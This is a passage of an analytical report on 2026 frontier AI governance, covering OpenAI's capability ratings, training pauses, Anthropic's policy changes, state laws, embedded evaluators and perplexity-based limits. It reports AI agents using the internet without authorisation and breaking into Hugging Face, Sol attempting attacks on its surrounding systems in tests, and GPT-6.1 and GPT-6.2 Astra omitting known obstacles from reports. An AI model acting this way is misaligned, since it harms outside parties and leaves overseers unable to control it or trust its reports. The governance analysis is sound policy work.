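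However, a flaw in the set-up gave the models more initial access to the network than the institute had intended (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). This makes the Astra models' success a little less impressive and Sol's failure stronger evidence of limited capability. The institute treats its results as minimum estimates, so Sol might do better with more elicitation. The reported results do not include the internal model.

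On this evidence, OpenAI was probably right to rate Sol below Astra, and there is little sign that it held back the Astra results. But the internal model may well have qualified as Critical under the second route by 11 July, and the record contains no published reasoning for rating it lower. If it did qualify, OpenAI gave its first Critical rating 52 days late, and to a different model.

In practice the delay mattered less than it might appear from that number, because OpenAI quarantined the internal model and stopped much of the risky work within days of finding out. A Critical rating in July would still have required OpenAI to specify the standard its safeguards had to meet before development continued. Rating Sol Critical would have had greater consequences for the company, because Sol was already on sale. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products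 would have prevented the break-in.

### Which evidence led to which decision

On a simple reading of the year, a capability result led to restrictions, incidents led to pauses, and an alignment result stopped a release, though this fits some of the decisions better than others.

OpenAI added extra monitoring on 7 August because of Astra's cyber results, and Astra was not involved in the break-in. The emergency stop in July appears to have been a response to the break-in, because it came immediately afterwards and before the Astra finding.

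The cause of the two-week training pause is less clear. OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its post that day it cited both the incident and Astra. Two weeks later it said it had paused training after the incident to harden its training systems. Both probably contributed, and nobody outside the company can say whether either would have been enough alone. The September pause is better evidence that incidents lead to pauses, because it followed a single event, which OpenAI gave as the reason.

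An incident is also evidence about alignment. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the break-in as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's later tests support this view. They gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra, the better hacker, never did. A company that looked only at capability would have wrongly ranked Astra as the more dangerous model in this respect.

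The capability level can't explain OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI released the models before and after it at the Critical level. The September incident may have contributed, since the decision came during the second pause and Hale's headline attributed it to security worries, but the only reason OpenAI gave was the model's behaviour.

It gave no score, though, and the next release makes the standard harder to work out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Poor reporting to users was one of the two faults that had led to GPT-6.1's cancellation. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and still slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, but without a published limit outsiders cannot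 tell whether OpenAI held GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra to the same standard.

OpenAI acted on the Astra results within one night because its framework already defined a Critical cyber capability and explained why it mattered. But it took almost eight weeks to respond adequately to the agents' first unauthorised use of the internet, although some employees had seen signs of it in May. A rule requiring staff to stop the run and notify a named executive whenever a model in training had unplanned internet access would have applied more than six weeks before the break-in.

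## What holds a company to its thresholds

OpenAI decided by itself that Astra was Critical, that its safeguards were sufficient, and that it could release the model two days later. Anthropic also decided by itself when it had reached its acceleration threshold. At both companies, the people who would lose from a pause also write the threshold, run most of the tests and interpret the results. Their rivals may also continue during a pause.

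Whether a pause makes financial sense for a company can depend on whether its competitor pauses too. Suppose pausing alone would cost the company $2 billion because customers would move to the competitor, but if both paused, each would lose only $0.5 billion. Suppose a pause would also save the company $0.7 billion in expected lawsuits and repairs. It would then lose $1.3 billion overall by pausing alone, but gain $0.2 billion if both paused. The harm to the public may be far larger, but it does not enter either company's accounts.

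Caution can also benefit a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. But he concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

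### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In 2023, METR had raised a similar worry about voluntary commitments.

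Anthropic has a point, since a pause by one of several equally advanced companies would hardly delay the first dangerous model. But the new condition frees Anthropic from the pledge in a close race, when it is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also has to judge its lead without knowing how good its rivals' unreleased models are.

Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice if this were true. The old pledge tied a pause to test results and the state of the safeguards, whereas this one depends on what the chief executive believes.

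Anthropic has since done more than version 3 seems to require. It announced its six-week delay even though, according to Amodei, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. However, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic itself will judge whether it has made enough progress by January, and will extend the delay if it hasn't.

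OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI meets the conditions described earlier, including staying more protective than that developer. The reasoning is that once attackers can get a dangerous capability elsewhere, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent little additional harm.

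Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter stops 90 per cent. OpenAI could lower its standard to 91 per cent and still stop more than its rival, but it would let through nine times as many dangerous requests as before. It could argue that this adds little risk, because attackers already have the rival's model. If every company reasons this way, they will all lower their standards to about the level of the least careful company.

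The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* nevertheless approved of the clause, partly because OpenAI promises to share information showing that it remains more protective. The reviewer also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. But he didn't trust the company to keep its promise, since he says it ignored an earlier one, in the 2023 framework, to have its evaluations independently audited.

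### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Companies can show compliance by signing the code of practice. Signatories promise to define measurable risk tiers, bring in outside evaluators (with some exceptions), and report the theft of a model's weights within five days. They also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. This last promise comes closest to a legal duty to act on a capability result, although each company proposes its own standard for "acceptable".

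California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their capability thresholds. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. SB 53 does not require an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it.

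New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor had it rewritten to follow California's approach. Illinois has done the same with SB 315.

In California, a company has to act on a test result only if its own framework requires it. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. These rules make it harder for a company to break a commitment quietly, but do little to stop it from withdrawing one.

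A company may also keep the document it writes to comply with the law separate from its main safety policy. OpenAI has done this with its Frontier Governance Framework, and thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. If a company commits to less in the legal document, it can break its stricter policy without violating SB 53.

Older laws may close some of that gap. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he is suing under the state's unfair competition law and alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI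 give up any profits from the disputed practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

If Bonta wins on the deception claim, companies will find it riskier to make safety promises they do not keep. They could respond by keeping their promises or by promising less.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, whereas an outsider working inside the company might notice a broken promise earlier. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading developer give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access. They would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access, as Singh (2026)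 reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

The agreements that followed differ considerably. In June, METR still needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Anthropic terms below come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the OpenAI terms come mostly from thezvi.

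| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
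| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and alignment tests | No results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |

METR has the strongest position at Anthropic. Even so, the redactions in its November assessment showed how much evidence a company can remove while leaving the conclusions in place. At OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers would at least learn that something is missing. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its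 work essential.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has too much control over the assessments, since it often approves the individual researchers and chooses which staff they can speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but thezvi, who welcomes the choice of evaluators, reaches a similar conclusion. He adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's primary job. A second Transluce study, planned for early 2027, would come closer to doing this, because Transluce would also learn how test results influence model release decisions.

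Both companies also choose their own evaluators. OpenAI had considered buying one of its four evaluators, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares embedded evaluators, do not need an invitation and can order a bank to change what it does. The published terms give no evaluator at either company the power to stop a training run.

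### What a stock-market listing adds

The risk that investors would sue gave Anthropic a reason to disclose in its prospectus that it had met its acceleration threshold. Once listed, a company must report regularly to its shareholders, and its executives can face personal penalties for misleading them. Lawsuits and personal penalties are stronger sanctions than any in a safety framework.

Securities law, however, protects investors, who care about what affects the value of their shares. A danger that falls mainly on outsiders may not count as important to them. Listed companies must report certain events within four business days, but a model crossing a capability threshold is not one of them.

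The same law can discourage voluntary disclosure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi suggests that Anthropic may find it hard to publish new measurements of its progress, because an investor could ask why they weren't in the prospectus. He also quotes the prospectus's statement that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors therefore can't treat the call as a commitment by the company.

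Shareholders may also press for faster releases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) cites the gap between Anthropic's own 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone as a sign of such pressure. Yet Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day he announced the wait and the six-week delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, partly because Amodei's essay also contained other news. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in several software companies fell after he wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

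### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, both companies proposed rules that would apply to their rivals as well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity, the measure of how poorly a model predicts text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out his case. As a model reads a text, it gives a probability to every possible next token. The score depends on the probabilities, *p*, that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

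log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the log-perplexity is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, or about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 would have a log-perplexity of 0.65 and a perplexity of 1.9.

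On OpenAI's main test, which uses the company's internal code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they can monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say in the company's statement of 30 November that they would start with monitoring because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

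Perplexity has two advantages over the indicators companies use now. It should stay informative after benchmarks saturate, and it reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. But because it doesn't reflect gains from reasoning, it would have been a poor warning sign between 2023 and 2025. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Time horizons rose from minutes to hours over the same period.

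Choosing the number is also hard. No text is perfectly predictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of the remaining gap, though the score would drop by only about a tenth. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring large gains in ability. He set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

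Comparing companies is also difficult because their models' tokens can differ in length. If one model's tokens average four characters and another's average five, a log-perplexity of 0.8 for the first is equivalent to 1.0 for the second, since both come to 0.2 per character. Measuring per byte of text would solve this, but the companies would still need to use the same test. Microsoft has shown that this can be done. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test with the same tokens and got 0.819, close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a company that has the text of a shared test could train on it and get a misleading score.

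### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
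- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models and audit the companies.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except through safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
- A model above a set capability threshold would have to meet matching standards of safety and security.

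The authorities could block training, internal use or release. Unlike California's approach, this would require a company to act on a capability result even if its own framework did not.

The waiting period limits how often AI can help build better AI. Even if training took no time, a company could complete at most 26 rounds a year with Anthropic's 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. The limit would matter most if development became very fast, which is the case Amodei fears. But it does not limit how much AI improves in each round. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, unless the law defined "much more capable" carefully.

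Amodei suggests that a qualified agency set the capability thresholds, but offers no numbers. thezvi criticises Anthropic for preferring capability tests to perplexity without naming a specific measure. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would do much to restrain a company that wanted to game them, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. By contrast, OpenAI's proposal names a measure but leaves enforcement open. A law could combine the two proposals by using perplexity as one of several indicators and giving an agency the power to halt a training run.

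### Objections to slowing down

Some critics think such an agency would be the real danger. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but never discusses the officials who would have the power to switch it off. An agency that can stop any training run could favour one company or yield to political pressure. Amodei wants it to follow clear procedures, but a law would also need to give companies a quick right of appeal.

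Le Pogam also argues that established companies would write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. The exemption for smaller companies only partly addresses this, since a challenger would take on the full cost of compliance just as it caught up with the leaders. However, Amodei would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had followed every rule, which a company seeking protection would not normally ask for.

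Another objection is that rivals will not wait. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, which is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's voluntary delay will slow the field. It is also a reason to support legislation, because a law would apply to Google too.

American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them, so a six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of the lead if Chinese developers keep their pace. He would combine the new rules with tighter controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and is less worried about losing it. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Such a pause would require each side to check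 what the others were training, but OpenAI says it does not even know whether other labs follow comparable safety standards.
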